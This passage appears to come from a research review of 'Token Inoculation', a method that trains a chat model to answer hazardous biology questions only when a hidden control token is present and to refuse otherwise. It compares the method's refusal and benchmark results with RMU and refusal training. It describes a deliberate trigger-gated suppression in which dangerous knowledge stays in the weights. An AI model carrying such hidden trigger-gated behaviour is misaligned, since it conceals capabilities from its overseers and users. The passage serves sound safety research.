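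The method takes an existing chat model and continues its pretraining on text in which the control token precedes each sentence that a scoring rule rates as hazardous. The model then trains on hazardous questions, learning to give the hazardous answer when the token precedes the answer and to refuse when the token is absent. The developer leaves the token out when serving the public, so the model should refuse by default.

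The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B. The first two columns come from multiple-choice tests, where refusals count as wrong, so a score can fall below the 25% expected from guessing. The other columns come from free-response questions. Language models judged whether each reply to a hazardous question contained details someone could act on.

| Method | WMDP biology correct (%) | MMLU subjects correct (%) | Hazardous questions refused (%) | Virology questions refused (%) | Hazardous replies with usable detail (%) |
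|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 79.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 45.0 |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 | 87.9 | 30.1 | 6.9 |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9 | 47.9 | 94.7 | 48.2 | 3.5 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 13.8 |

Refusal training alone blocked more hazardous answers than the other methods, but it also made the model refuse much of the general exam. RMU did almost as well as Token Inoculation on multiple-choice questions, but in free responses the RMU model mostly gave wrong answers instead of refusing, and a wrong answer can still contain dangerous details. Token Inoculation gave the best balance, although the model refused nearly a third of the ordinary virology questions. Results varied across the five models tested, with WMDP biology scores ranging from 17.4% to 30.2%. The Llama model with 8 billion weights kept only 78% of its original MMLU score.

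Lee, Han and Yun tested whether knowledge itself improves refusal by varying the share of correct answers in the training examples that contained the control token. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions without also refusing virology ones. The correlation was moderate (0.54 across 24 runs).

This result seems to conflict with Rathi and Radford's finding that removing medical tokens improved refusal, but they could both be right because the tests differed. Rathi and Radford tested whether a model could separate medicine from everything else, which it can do by detecting unfamiliar text. Lee, Han and Yun tested a distinction within biology, where both kinds of question use the same vocabulary. Token-filtered models had difficulty with a similar distinction, between medical fields.

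Token Inoculation is deliberate suppression by this field's standard, since the hazardous answers remain in the weights and training reinforces them. Typing the control token into a question did not elicit those answers, and refusals of hazardous questions rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%. But the design assumes that the developer keeps the weights private and controls where the token appears. Lee, Han and Yun exclude attackers who hold the weights, and say that an open release would need additional defences.
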